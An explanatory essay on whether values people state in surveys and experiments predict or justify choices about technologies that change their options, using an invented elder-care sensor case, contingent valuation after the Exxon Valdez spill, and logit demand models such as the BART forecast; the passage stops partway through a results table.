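# Whether stated human values can be extrapolated to technologies that change the options people face

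## What it means to extrapolate a stated value

Extrapolating a stated value means using what people have said they care about under one set of conditions to draw a conclusion about other conditions. A stated value is whatever a person says is good, important or worth protecting when asked. Elicitation is any procedure for getting these answers, from opinion surveys to staged choices.

Governments and companies benefit most from survey answers before a technology arrives, when they can still decide whether to fund it, restrict it or leave it alone. But that is also when respondents know least about the technology and about themselves as its users. In *Axiological Futurism*, a paper on how to study the future of values, Danaher observes that people who think about the future often allow for great technological change while assuming that human values will stay roughly the same. Anyone who applies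 an earlier survey answer to a new technology makes the same assumption, usually without stating it.

### An invented case

Suppose a town council asks residents about home sensors, not yet built, that would let a family know whether an old relative living alone is up, eating and moving about as usual. The council asks how important it is that old people keep their privacy at home, and most residents answer "very important". It also asks whether they would want the sensors in their own family, and most say no.

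Marta, one of the residents, has an 81-year-old father who lives alone across town. She gives both of the usual answers. She also visits him every day after work and thinks a daughter should.

Eight years later the sensors go on sale at a low price. Could the council have concluded from the survey that few families would buy them? Could it have concluded that families who did buy them would be acting against their own values?

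### Value, attitude, norm, preference, choice

Marta's concern for privacy is a value. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2003), written for the European Social Survey, lists six features of values on which most theorists agree. Values are beliefs bound up with feeling. They refer to desirable goals, they apply across many situations, and people use them as standards for judging actions, policies and other people. They are also ordered by importance, and the trade-off among all the values relevant to a situation guides action. So we learn rather little from knowing that Marta values privacy unless we also know what she would give up for it.

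Marta's "no" to the sensors is an attitude, which Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021) describe in *Attitudes and Values* as a like or dislike of a particular thing. People can hold the same attitude because of different values. Marta may reject the sensors because she cares about privacy, while her neighbour rejects them because he thinks families should look after their own. This is why Schwartz warns that inferring people's value priorities from their attitudes is hazardous.

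"Visit your father every day" is a norm, a rule about what people ought to do in a certain kind of situation. Groups have norms too, and *Values* (2015), an overview of the psychology of values, describes a group's value-based norms as prescribing what is right or moral for its members to do. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) distinguishes values, which concern whether states of affairs are good, from rules of conduct, which concern whether actions are right. A value can suggest an action without requiring it. Marta values privacy, but she can't work out from that alone whether she should ring before she lets herself in.

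The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, always of the form "this person prefers X to Y", and logicians usually define preferences over a specified set of alternatives. "Marta values privacy" is not a preference in this sense because it names only one thing. "Marta prefers daily visits to a care home" is a preference, but the sensors are not one of the two options it compares.

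A choice is what Marta actually does. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choices, without reference to mental states. On that definition, Marta had no preference about the sensors when the council asked her, because she had never had the chance to buy or refuse them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists have not adopted this definition. If preferences are mental evaluations, a person can in principle rank an option before anyone sells it, so the council's question makes sense.

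### A scheme of values, beliefs and options

A person's choice depends on her values, her factual beliefs about what each option would lead to, and her option set, meaning the alternatives actually open to her at the time.

Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, offer a way of writing this down that also shows where extrapolation gets difficult. They treat each option as a point with a position on several dimensions, such as safety, privacy and company. At any given time only some of the dimensions move the person, and they call these "motivationally salient". They then assume two things. A person is indifferent between two options that agree on every salient dimension. And, roughly, when new dimensions become salient, this can change the ranking of two options only if the options differ on one of them. Given some technical conditions, including at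 least three dimensions that can each sway the person alone, they prove that her preferences then fit a simple sum:

*u*<sub>S</sub>(*x*) = Σ *v*<sub>j</sub>(*x*<sub>j</sub>), adding over every dimension *j* in *S*

Here *S* is the set of salient dimensions, *x*<sub>j</sub> is the position of option *x* on dimension *j*, and *v*<sub>j</sub> is how much the person values that position. She prefers the option with the higher total.

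With made-up numbers for Marta it looks like this:

| Option | Safety | Privacy | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily visits | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Care home | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Sensors and a weekly visit | 7 | 3 | 1 |

At the time of the survey, only safety and privacy affect her choice. Visits score 8 and the care home 7, so she visits. She imagines that the sensors include cameras, so she gives them 0 for privacy and 7 in total, and answers "no". When the product arrives, she learns that it has no cameras. Its total is now 10, so she buys it.

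This is the easy case, because Marta's behaviour has reversed but her values have not changed. She has a new option and a better idea of what it is like. Standard rational choice theory explains every change of preference this way, by assuming that people's fundamental preferences stay fixed while their information changes. Dietrich and List think we should not underestimate how much the theory can explain. If all cases were like this one, the council could have got the right answer by describing the device more accurately.

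The hard case comes a year later, when Marta no longer worries about her father's safety and notices how much the daily visits had meant to both of them. Company is now salient to her, so visits score 13 and the sensors 11, and she goes back to visiting. She has learned no new fact, because she always knew that sensors don't provide company.

Saying that Marta "learned" how much company matters would redescribe this change as new information, and Dietrich and List think that such redescriptions mostly fail. One of their arguments is that salience can also be lost. They imagine a poor person who grows rich and stops caring about poverty but still remembers everything he knew about it, so it is hard to say what he has learned.

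An outside observer may not be able to tell the two cases apart. Suppose that instead of missing the visits, Marta had found out that the manufacturer sells the data. The privacy score would fall to 0 and the sensors' total to 7, and she would still go back to visiting. The council could have predicted this with a better-informed survey, but to predict that she would go back because she missed the visits, it would have had to foresee a change in Marta.

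More than salience can change. In the model, the worth attached to each position stays fixed, but van de Poel and Kudina describe people reinterpreting a value to fit a new situation, giving it more or less weight against other values, and sometimes forming a value that nobody held before. Marta, who used to think of privacy as not being watched, might come to think of it as not being watched by strangers. She would then score the sensors differently on privacy even though the facts had not changed.

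### Underlying values and derived norms

New technology is more likely to affect some stated values than others. An underlying value is something a person cares about for its own sake, or nearly so, such as her father's welfare. A derived norm is a rule she holds because it serves an underlying value under particular conditions. For example, "visit him every day" makes sense while visiting is the only way to find out whether he has fallen. Sensors that can detect a fall remove that condition, and with it at least part of the reason for the rule.

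If the council had asked only about the norm, it would have recorded strong support for daily visiting and might have predicted that people would keep doing it. A question about the welfare of old people would have produced an answer more likely to last, but nearly everybody favours that, so the council would have learned almost nothing about sensors. Survey designers face an awkward trade-off, because answers about more fundamental values are more likely to hold when people's options change but less useful for resolving specific questions.

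Theorists draw the line between the two in different places. Danaher argues that views about what is good or bad ultimately drive views about what is right or wrong, though he allows that others may dispute this. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, describes a related distinction drawn by the psychologist Milton Rokeach between terminal values, which are desirable end-states such as self-respect, and instrumental values, which are ways of behaving such as politeness. Schwartz sees no good reason to count ways of behaving as values. The philosopher John Dewey held that every end is provisional and a means to some further end, which is one reason the definition above includes "or nearly so".

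A rough test that doesn't require settling this is whether the person would keep the rule if it stopped serving the value. If Marta would still visit daily with the sensors installed and working, the rule was never only about safety. But she may not know whether she would until the sensors are in.

### Use, approval and justification

The council might want to know whether people will use the sensors, whether people will approve of them, or whether what people value would justify using them. These questions are easy to confuse, especially when a survey report gives "public support" as a single figure.

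An answer that privacy at home is very important is weak evidence about whether people will use sensors there. Sales will depend on the price and on who buys the sensors, often a daughter who wants to monitor her father. They will also depend on what else is available. Once sensors exist, employers may stop letting staff leave early to check on their parents, and Marta could then no longer visit daily. Between sensors and a care home, she chooses the sensors, by 11 to 10, although she ranks them below daily visits.

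The same answer is more relevant to approval, but only for residents who connect the device with privacy. Hanel and colleagues note that a value is less likely to predict an attitude when people do not see the attitude as expressing that value. A resident may value privacy highly but not think of a signal that the kettle has been on as private.

If the extrapolation is meant as justification, the answer counts as a reason against the sensors, to be weighed against safety and the family's other concerns using true beliefs about the device. Families could buy the sensors and approve of them while wrongly believing that the data never leaves the house. Their values would then count against the purchase, even if sales were high and opinion polls showed strong approval.

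*Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, an article on risky technologies, warns policymakers that social acceptance does not capture everything that matters morally about a technology, particularly when its risks cross borders or fall on later generations. Ethical acceptability is a wider standard than whether people's values justify a technology, because those people may be indifferent to someone they ought to care about.

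### The inference, step by step

Residents said they value privacy at home, and the council draws a conclusion from this about sensors that did not exist at the time. The inference requires four steps, any of which can fail.

1. **The answer records a real value.** *Knowing What You Want (2011)* describes it as an article of faith among researchers that people have reasonably well-defined opinions, which careful questioning can bring out. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, hold that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and have to construct specific preferences from more basic values, with the help of whatever cues are around. If so, Marta's answer about privacy may be sound while her "no" to the device is something she put together on the spot, partly from the wording of the question.

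2. **The value applies to the new option.** Two people who both endorse equality may have different things in mind, one thinking of treating all children alike and the other of equal pay for women and men. When Marta endorsed privacy she may have been picturing neighbours at the window. Nor does a ranking of the old options always fix where a new one belongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that can be filled in exactly one way, gaps that can be filled in several ways, and gaps that cannot be filled because the person has no common footing for the comparison. Only a gap of the first kind gives the council a single right answer to find.

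3. **The value survives the arrival of the technology.** This is the hard case again. More careful questioning does much less good here than at the first two steps, because the value that will matter may not yet exist in anyone the council could ask.

4. **The value holds for the group concerned.** The council heard mostly from people of Marta's age. The sensors will watch people of her father's age, and eight years on some of the respondents will have joined them. A neighbouring town, or another country, that borrows the result adds a further leap.

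Weaknesses in such a chain compound quickly. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold about 41% of the time. A forecast of use can still be right when a step has failed. If the sensors sold badly because they were hard to install, for example, the council would seem to have been right about privacy.

A justification can't succeed by luck in this way, and a failure at the third step raises a further problem for it. If Marta's values changed after living with the sensors, someone has to decide whether to judge the purchase by her earlier values, her later ones, or the idealised values she would hold with better information, reasoning or experience.

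## How surveys and experiments elicit values

Whether Marta's answer about privacy reflects a real value depends partly on how the council asked. It used the simplest method, which is to ask directly how important privacy is. Social scientists have several other methods, which differ in how much respondents learn about what they are judging and whether they have to weigh it against anything else. Both differences matter a great deal when respondents are judging something that does not exist yet.

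### Value inventories

A value inventory is a questionnaire about what matters to people in general, rather than about any particular object. The first eleven rounds of the European Social Survey used a 21-item inventory designed by Schwartz. Each item described a person, and respondents rated how much that person was like them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) presents the shorter version that replaced it in round 12. Its items include "It is important to this person to be personally safe and secure", which measures security, and "It is important to this person to develop their own opinions", which measures self-direction.

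To score the answers, researchers reverse the scale so that 6 means "very much like me", then average the items that belong to each value. They usually then subtract the person's average across all the items. GESIS, a German social science institute that documents survey scales, recommends this correction, called centring, because some people give high ratings to everything. Suppose Marta scores 5 on security and averages 5.2 overall, while her neighbour scores 4 and averages 3.1. Their centred scores are −0.2 and +0.9, so security matters more to the neighbour relative to his other values, even though he rated it lower than Marta did. A centred score measures a priority within one person. It doesn't show whether Marta cares more about everything than her neighbour does, because centring removes that difference along with differences in how people use the scale.

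An inventory can be applied to any technology, including one nobody has encountered, but it usually won't settle much. None of the 20 new items mentions privacy. For Marta's father, the closest items are probably personal safety and making his own decisions about his life. His scores might show which matters more to him, but not whether he thinks a motion sensor takes any decision away from him. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, argue that Schwartz's values are too abstract to link directly to behaviour. They imagine a polluting factory that also brings jobs. One person defends it as good for the community and another opposes it as bad for the community, so the same value supports both sides.

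When Sommer and colleagues tested the new items on 21 people in Germany, Ukrainian refugees asked whether to answer as their pre-war or current selves. The team added the word "now" to the instructions. This makes the question clearer, but it also makes explicit that the score applies to a particular date and set of circumstances.

### Repeated social surveys

The World Values Survey, which began in 1981, covers more concrete matters. Every few years, interviewers ask national samples many of the same questions. Respondents say how important family, work and religion are in their lives, pick the qualities that children should learn at home, and rate how justifiable acts such as divorce and euthanasia are on a ten-point scale. Analysts report averages and percentages by country and year, and combine some answers into broader scales, such as one from "survival" to "self-expression" values.

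The survey is good for tracking change in a whole population. But each wave normally reaches different people, so a shift in a country's average could mean either that individuals changed their minds, much as Marta did, or that younger people replaced older ones.

The questions about future technology are very general. In one item, respondents say whether more emphasis on developing technology would be good, bad, or something they don't mind. Naming a specific device would not necessarily help, because people will give opinions on things they have hardly thought about. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, note that close to a quarter of Americans choose "don't know" on most attitude questions when interviewers offer that option, but pick a substantive answer when interviewers don't.

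### Contingent valuation

Contingent valuation estimates willingness to pay, the most a household would give up, for something people can't buy in a market, usually a public programme. The researcher describes the programme and asks whether the respondent would support it at a given cost. The method is called "contingent" because the value depends on the scenario described.

The best-known application followed the Exxon Valdez tanker spill, which released 11 million gallons of crude oil into Alaska's Prince William Sound in 1989. Most Americans would never visit the Sound, so their behaviour didn't show what keeping it unspoiled was worth to them. The State of Alaska, preparing to sue, paid for a national survey, which Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) describe in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*. Interviewers spent almost half of a 40-minute visit showing maps and photographs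 and explaining the damage. They said that scientists expected the bird populations to recover within three to five years and that the spill threatened none of the bird species with extinction. Then they described a ten-year programme in which two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound, and asked how respondents would vote if their household had to pay a one-time tax for it. The survey randomly assigned each household one of four tax amounts.

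| One-time tax | Share voting for the programme |
|---|---|
| $10 | 67.4% |
| $30 | 51.7% |
| $60 | 50.6% |
| $120 | 34.2% |

No one in this table named a maximum, but the votes put limits on it. A household that votes yes at $30 would pay at least $30. Because the four groups are alike apart from the price they heard, the drop in support between two prices estimates the share of households whose maximum lies between them. About 15.7% (67.4 − 51.7) would pay $10 but not $30. If we count each household at the bottom of its range, and the 32.6% who would not pay $10 at zero, we get a lower bound for the average:

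(0.157 × $10) + (0.011 × $30) + (0.164 × $60) + (0.342 × $120) ≈ $53

Carson and colleagues also asked each household about a second price, which was higher if the household had accepted the first price and lower if it had refused. Using both answers, they estimated the lower bound at $53.60.

Estimating an actual average rather than a lower bound requires assuming a shape for the curve between and beyond the prices. One standard shape gives a mean of $97 and a median of $30. A version that lets some households value the programme at exactly zero lowers the mean to $79. Scaling up to all English-speaking households gives a total of $2.8 billion using the median and $7.19 billion using the $79 mean, both from the same votes. The median is roughly the tax at which a referendum would tie. Economists need the mean to add up benefits, but a few households with strong feelings can shift it a lot.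 Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) warn that a single yes or no from each person carries so little information that the estimates can be imprecise and unreliable.

The estimate also depends on what respondents believed. Some doubted that escort ships would work. Carson and colleagues calculate that the median would have been $42 instead of $30 if everyone had thought the ships completely effective. This matters for a new technology because people can only guess how well it will perform. A low figure for home sensors might mean that residents care little about falls, or that they don't expect the sensors to detect any.

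### The NOAA panel

Exxon sponsored a conference volume that was highly critical of the method. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the rules for oil-spill claims, then appointed a panel of social scientists to decide whether such surveys could be trusted. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow chaired the panel.

The Alaska survey had already followed most of the panel's 1993 guidelines. The panel said researchers should draw a random sample and interview people in person. They should pose the question as a vote on a tax, because few people ever have to name a dollar value for a public good and an open question encourages exaggeration. They should ask what people would pay to prevent damage, not what compensation they would want, and when they have a choice of design, lean towards the one that gives the lower estimate. Respondents should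 hear about similar places that remain undamaged, have a "no answer" option, and explain their votes. The panel also wanted interviewers to remind people that paying would leave them less money for other things, which it thought even the best surveys did poorly.

The panel concluded that if researchers broadly followed this advice, their estimates would be "reliable enough to be the starting point" for a court assessing damages. It placed the burden of proof on the survey's designers. It would call a survey unreliable if, for instance, many people refused to answer, or respondents did not understand the task or believe the scenario.

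Arrow and colleagues thought the problem resembled estimating demand for a product that does not exist yet. Market researchers had learned that surveys predict relative demand better than absolute demand. The panel therefore suggested describing a few standard oil spills and asking people whether they would pay more or less to prevent a new one. The town council could similarly ask residents to compare sensors with an alarm pendant, which many families already know. This would probably produce steadier answers than asking for a price. It would help less if the sensors turned out to differ from the pendant in a way nobody had thought to mention.

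### Scope and embedding

If people are valuing the thing the researcher describes, they should generally pay more for more of it. The panel cited several surveys in which they did not. William Desvousges and colleagues found that people would pay as much on average to save 2,000 migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. In a study by Daniel Kahneman, people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than the lakes in one region.

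Economists use the term "insensitivity to scope" when survey respondents offer about the same amount of money to protect very different numbers of birds. Critics attribute this to a "warm glow", meaning that respondents are paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, which is much the same for any number of birds. On this reading, the dollar figure measures approval of the cause.

Other explanations are more innocent. The bird survey told respondents that 2,000 birds were "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 were "about 2%", so both losses may have seemed small. People may also care a lot about having some of a good and not much about having more. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, collect 13 explanations from the literature, several of them compatible with ordinary economic theory. They also asked Norwegians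 what they would pay to prevent an Arctic oil spill, showing each group one of four spill sizes. Only the smallest and largest spills produced clearly different answers, 1,086 and 1,869 kroner. The pattern became more sensible when they accounted for how likely respondents thought the prevention was to happen, and when they excluded people whose follow-up answers revealed problems. They conclude that failing a scope test is not enough reason to reject a study.

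The overall record of contingent valuation surveys is not reassuring. *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods* (Burrows, Newman and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 111 studies and found that 54% failed the scope test, which checks whether people would pay more for a larger amount of the good. In 12 of the 21 studies that allowed the calculation, the scope elasticity was below 0.2, which means that doubling the amount raised willingness to pay by less than about 15%. *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods* (Whitehead, 2024) notes that BP funded the book in which this review appeared. An oil company has an obvious interest in the conclusion. A large government survey after BP's Deepwater Horizon spill did pass. Households would pay at least $136 on average to prevent a shorter list of injuries and $153 to prevent a longer one, although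 the second figure is only an eighth higher.

Embedding is a looser term for cases where people value a thing differently depending on whether they consider it alone or as part of a package. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* points out that economic theory predicts some of these effects and rules out others. For example, theory predicts that a household that has just paid to clean one lake will offer less to clean a second, because it has less money left and already has a clean lake to visit.

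The adding-up test is meant to separate the two kinds of effect. It compares what people would pay for a package with the sum of what they would pay for its parts, each valued as an addition to the parts already provided. Desvousges, Mathews and Train reported in 2015 that their survey on river and lake quality failed the test. Whitehead, in *A replication of willingness-to-pay estimates*, reanalysed their data with three other estimates and found no significant difference between the two amounts in two of them. Desvousges and his co-authors (2020) replied that an earlier reanalysis by Whitehead had accidentally left out observations, and that the survey failed the test once they restored them. The result can therefore depend on how the analyst estimates willingness to pay, even when nobody disputes the responses.

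Scaling up a survey answer is risky. If residents say they would pay $10 a month for one sensor, the council can't assume that they would pay more for a full system. They may have been thinking of the general idea of keeping old people safe rather than of one sensor.

### Choice experiments

In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose between options that the researcher describes as bundles of attributes. Marta might see a card like this one:

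| | Sensor A | Sensor B | No sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the alerts | Family | Family and a care company | – |
| Where the data stay | In the home | With the manufacturer | – |
| Monthly cost | $30 | $15 | $0 |

She would pick one, then see further cards with different combinations. A statistical model estimates the weight of each attribute from many people's choices. Suppose that keeping the data in the home has a weight of 0.6 and each extra dollar a month has a weight of −0.05. The average respondent would then pay 0.6 ÷ 0.05 = $12 a month to keep the data at home. The $12 is a rate of exchange between two attributes, so it is more useful for designing a sensor than for judging whether sensors are a good idea.

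Hanley and Czajkowski (2019), in *The Role of Stated Preference Valuation Methods in Understanding Choices*, say a clear advantage of these hypothetical methods is that they can cover things that do not exist, such as a new forest park or cleaner air than a city has ever had. But the researcher has to know which attributes will matter. Marta eventually gave up her sensors because she missed her father's company, and a researcher would be unlikely to list "company" on a card about motion sensors.

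Respondents also need a reason to answer truthfully. According to Hanley and Czajkowski, they must believe that their answers could affect what happens, payment must be compulsory for everyone if the project goes ahead, and respondents must see the question as a take-it-or-leave-it offer with no bearing on later choices. The Alaska survey came close to meeting these conditions, since a tax would bind everyone. A survey about a consumer product doesn't, because Marta can say yes to encourage the manufacturer and then decline to buy. Such answers are one source of hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay.

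Gibson and Burton (2009), in *Choice Experiments*, raise another difficulty with treating the weights as values. People may care about an attribute only as a means to something else. The weight Marta puts on having a sensor in every room would then combine how much she cares about her father's safety with how much safety she thinks each extra sensor adds. If she learned that one sensor in the hall works just as well, the weight would fall sharply, even though she cared about her father as much as before. Gibson and Burton propose asking separately how attributes contribute to the outcome and how much people value it. These extra questions would be well worth asking about a new technology, because people's beliefs about what each attribute does are likely to be the first thing to change.

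### Moral vignettes

A moral vignette is a short story about a decision. Respondents read it and say what someone ought to do or how wrong an action was. Researchers randomly vary the details between respondents and compare the answers, which shows how much each detail affects people's judgement.

Vignettes are an easy way to present technology that people have never used. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan described a self-driving car that could either kill ten pedestrians or sacrifice its one passenger. About three-quarters of participants thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger, yet participants were much keener to buy a car that would protect its passengers. The Moral Machine later put similar dilemmas to millions of people online.

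The stories are clear because readers know exactly who will die in each case. A real self-driving car has to act on uncertain estimates, and its owner will rarely think about such cases. The answers are therefore better evidence of which principles people endorse than of how they will feel after a year of commuting in one.

### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

In a deliberative poll, a format developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of people answers a questionnaire. They then read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups with moderators, question experts, and answer the same questionnaire again. The result is the change in their answers. Members of a citizens' assembly usually meet over a longer period and vote on recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 citizens and a chair.

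Discussion can change people's opinions a lot, but it does not always do so. When Texas electricity companies held deliberative polls in the late 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. Gibson and Burton summarise two experiments by MacMillan, Hanley and Lienhoop that combined contingent valuation with extra information and, for some participants, group discussion. For reintroducing the red kite, a bird of prey, people's final willingness to pay differed from their initial figure, apparently because they had had time to think and more information. For wind power, neither the level of information nor the discussion significantly changed the average, although people who had started with little information lowered their figure after hearing about the drawbacks.

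Deliberation is the best of these methods for correcting false beliefs about a new device, because participants can ask how it works and argue about who would control the data. But a weekend of discussion doesn't give them the experience of living with the device.

### Do surveys find preferences or make them?

These instruments assume, to different degrees, that respondents already hold the values or preferences they are asked to report. The economist Jerry Hausman rejects this assumption. In a 2012 criticism quoted by the OECD, he charged that respondents to contingent valuation surveys "invent their answers on the fly". Fischhoff and colleagues take the milder view that people construct specific preferences from more basic values.

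Some of the strongest evidence that people construct preferences when asked about them comes from an experiment that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971. They showed 173 students pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose between the bets in each pair. Later they saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Of the students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

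People sometimes choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. A person with a settled ranking should produce the same order either way. The usual explanation is that people focus on the size of the prize when they name a price and on the odds when they choose. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott, who hoped to show that the effect had no relevance to economics, used real money and found it too.

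Plott later proposed that people have consistent preferences but must discover them through practice and feedback. In a 1996 experiment, James Cox and Grether had people price bets in repeated auctions, and by the fifth round the prices mostly agreed with their choices. Information can have a similar effect. Gibson and Burton cite a study by Tkac on the harlequin duck, in which extra facts changed what economics students would pay but not what wildlife students would, presumably because the wildlife students already knew enough to have a view. Survey results can also be quite repeatable. The National Opinion Research Center in Chicago gave the Exxon Valdez questionnaire to a new national sample two years later and got almost identical estimates. This is evidence against the idea that people answer at random, though a carefully scripted interview could also lead two samples to construct the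 same answer.

The two views are closer than they sound. People may have stable preferences about outcomes, as Gibson and Burton suggest, and still make up a price for a sensor on the spot. Extrapolation is difficult because Plott's remedy takes practice, and nobody can practise with a device that does not exist. Before the sensors go on sale, the council should expect answers about them to depend heavily on the wording of the questions, even if residents would eventually form firm opinions.

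### Interviews by language models

Until recently, researchers had to choose between long interviews with a few people and fixed questions for many, but language models can now interview large numbers of people. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude interview 1,250 professionals about their use of AI at work, and in 2026 it published results from about 81,000 Claude users who had described what they hoped for and feared from the technology. The model asks follow-up questions, and researchers use software to sort the transcripts into themes and count how often each appears. The counts show what people bring up but don't measure how they would trade one thing off against another. A sample of people who already use a product is also very different from the random sample that the NOAA panel wanted.

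*What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a more structured method, in which a chatbot asked 500 Americans how an AI model should respond to someone facing a difficult personal decision. It kept asking questions until it could summarise what each person thought worth paying attention to in such a case. Other participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one summarised value to another. This produced a map of which values people consider wiser in which situations, rather than a score or a price.

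A conversation of this kind could suit an unfamiliar technology, because the respondent can ask what the device does before judging it. Marta would have found out straight away that the sensors had no cameras. But if people partly construct their preferences while answering, an interviewer that improvises its questions has more chances to influence the answers than a printed form does, and it may influence every respondent in the same direction. Arrow and colleagues had a similar worry about human interviewers, so they proposed that some respondents write their vote on a ballot and drop it in a sealed box, to check whether the interviewer's presence changed the answers. Researchers who use chatbots could run a comparable check by giving a random part of the sample the same information on paper.

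## Predicting choices when a new option is added

Economists use discrete choice models to a score a product that hasn't been built yet and predict how many people will choose it, using attribute weights from a choice experiment or from real purchases. The best-known success of these models is a forecast for BART, the electric railway that opened in the San Francisco Bay Area in the early 1970s.

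### The logit model

For a journey to work, the attributes might be the fare, the minutes on board and the minutes of walking. A standard textbook, *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009), splits the utility of an option, meaning how good it is for a particular person, into two parts:

*U*<sub>nj</sub> = *V*<sub>nj</sub> + *ε*<sub>nj</sub>

Here *n* is the person and *j* is the option. *V*<sub>nj</sub> is the part the researcher can calculate, and *ε*<sub>nj</sub> is everything else, such as habit, mood and attributes nobody measured. The calculable part is usually a weighted sum:

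*V*<sub>nj</sub> = Σ *β*<sub>k</sub> *x*<sub>njk</sub>, adding over every attribute *k*

where *x*<sub>njk</sub> is the amount of attribute *k* that option *j* has for person *n*, and *β*<sub>k</sub> is the weight of that attribute. This looks much like the sum we used for Marta, but in the simplest version everyone has the same weights.

People pick the option with the highest *U*. The researcher can't see *ε*, so she can only calculate how likely each choice is. If the random parts are independent of one another and all follow a certain curve, called the extreme value distribution, the probability that person *n* chooses option *i* is

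*P*<sub>n</sub>(*i*) = exp(*V*<sub>ni</sub>) / Σ exp(*V*<sub>nj</sub>), adding over every option *j* in *C*<sub>n</sub>

where *C*<sub>n</sub> is the person's option set and exp(*V*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *V*. This is the multinomial logit model. To estimate the weights, a computer searches for the values of *β* that make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

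In *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, Train (1977) reports weights estimated from the commutes of 771 Bay Area workers before BART opened. A minute of walking had a weight of −0.0689, so ten more minutes of walking in a round trip lower *V* by 0.689. This roughly halves the odds that someone takes the bus rather than driving, since exp(−0.689) is about 0.5. Comparing the walking weight with the one for cost, Train calculated that workers would give up 2.43 minutes' pay to avoid one minute of walking.

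To include a new option, the researcher determines its attributes, applies the same weights to them and adds the resulting term to the denominator. Averaging the new option's probability over everyone in the sample gives its predicted share.

### Red bus, blue bus

In the logit formula, the ratio of two options' probabilities doesn't depend on any third option, because both probabilities have the same denominator and it cancels out. TU Berlin's *Discussion of modeling assumptions* gives the ratio as exp(*V*<sub>i</sub>) / exp(*V*<sub>j</sub>), leaving aside a scale factor. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. It means that a new option must take customers from all the existing options in proportion to their shares.

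This goes wrong when the new option resembles an existing one. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* gives the standard example, in which commuters choose between a car and a red bus that take equally long, and only travel time counts. Both options have the same *V*, which we can set to 0, so each gets exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(0)) = 50%. If the bus company paints half its buses blue, the denominator has three equal terms and each option gets a third. The formula therefore predicts that a third of the drivers will switch to the bus, even though the paint doesn't change travel time.

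A nested logit model repairs this by grouping similar options into a "nest". The person in effect first chooses between the car and taking a bus, and then between the buses. IIA still holds within a nest but no longer holds across nests, as Athey and Imbens explain in *Discrete choice models with multiple unobserved choice characteristics*. In one common version, the two buses together enter the formula as

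(exp(*V*<sub>red</sub>/*λ*) + exp(*V*<sub>blue</sub>/*λ*))<sup>*λ*</sup>

where *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 for how much the options in the nest differ in ways the researcher hasn't measured. At *λ* = 1 we are back at the ordinary logit. As *λ* approaches 0, the buses become the same thing twice. With both *V*s at 0 the expression is 2<sup>*λ*</sup>, so the car's share is 1 / (1 + 2<sup>*λ*</sup>).

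| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paint | 50% | 50% | – |
| Ordinary logit | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Nested logit, *λ* = 0.2 | 46.5% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Nested logit, *λ* close to 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Marta's town has a similar problem. Suppose 60% of families with an old relative rely on daily visits, 30% on an alarm pendant and 10% on a care home. If a fifth of all families switch to sensors, the ordinary logit model assumes that a fifth of each group switches, so it predicts that visiting will fall from 60% to 48%. But sensors are much like pendants. If most of the families who switch are pendant users, visiting will hardly change and the model will have overstated the fall.

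To use nesting, a researcher must decide in advance which existing options the new one resembles. She also needs a value for *λ*, which she can estimate only if people have already chosen between at least two options in the nest. If pendants are the only device on the market, she has to guess the value of *λ*.

### The BART forecast

In ACCESS Magazine, the economist Daniel McFadden describes testing whether the logit model he developed for travel could predict demand for an entirely new form of transport, the San Francisco Bay Area's BART rail system. His team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973 and interviewed them again in 1975, when BART was running. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden forecast 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%.

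These figures have made BART the standard example of successful extrapolation. Train's report on the test, from the same research programme, is less favourable. Train applied the weights estimated before BART opened to commuters sampled after it opened. He treated BART as three options, according to how people reached the station.

| How commuters reached BART | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
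| On foot | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| By bus | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| By car | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All BART | 12.3% | 6.8% |

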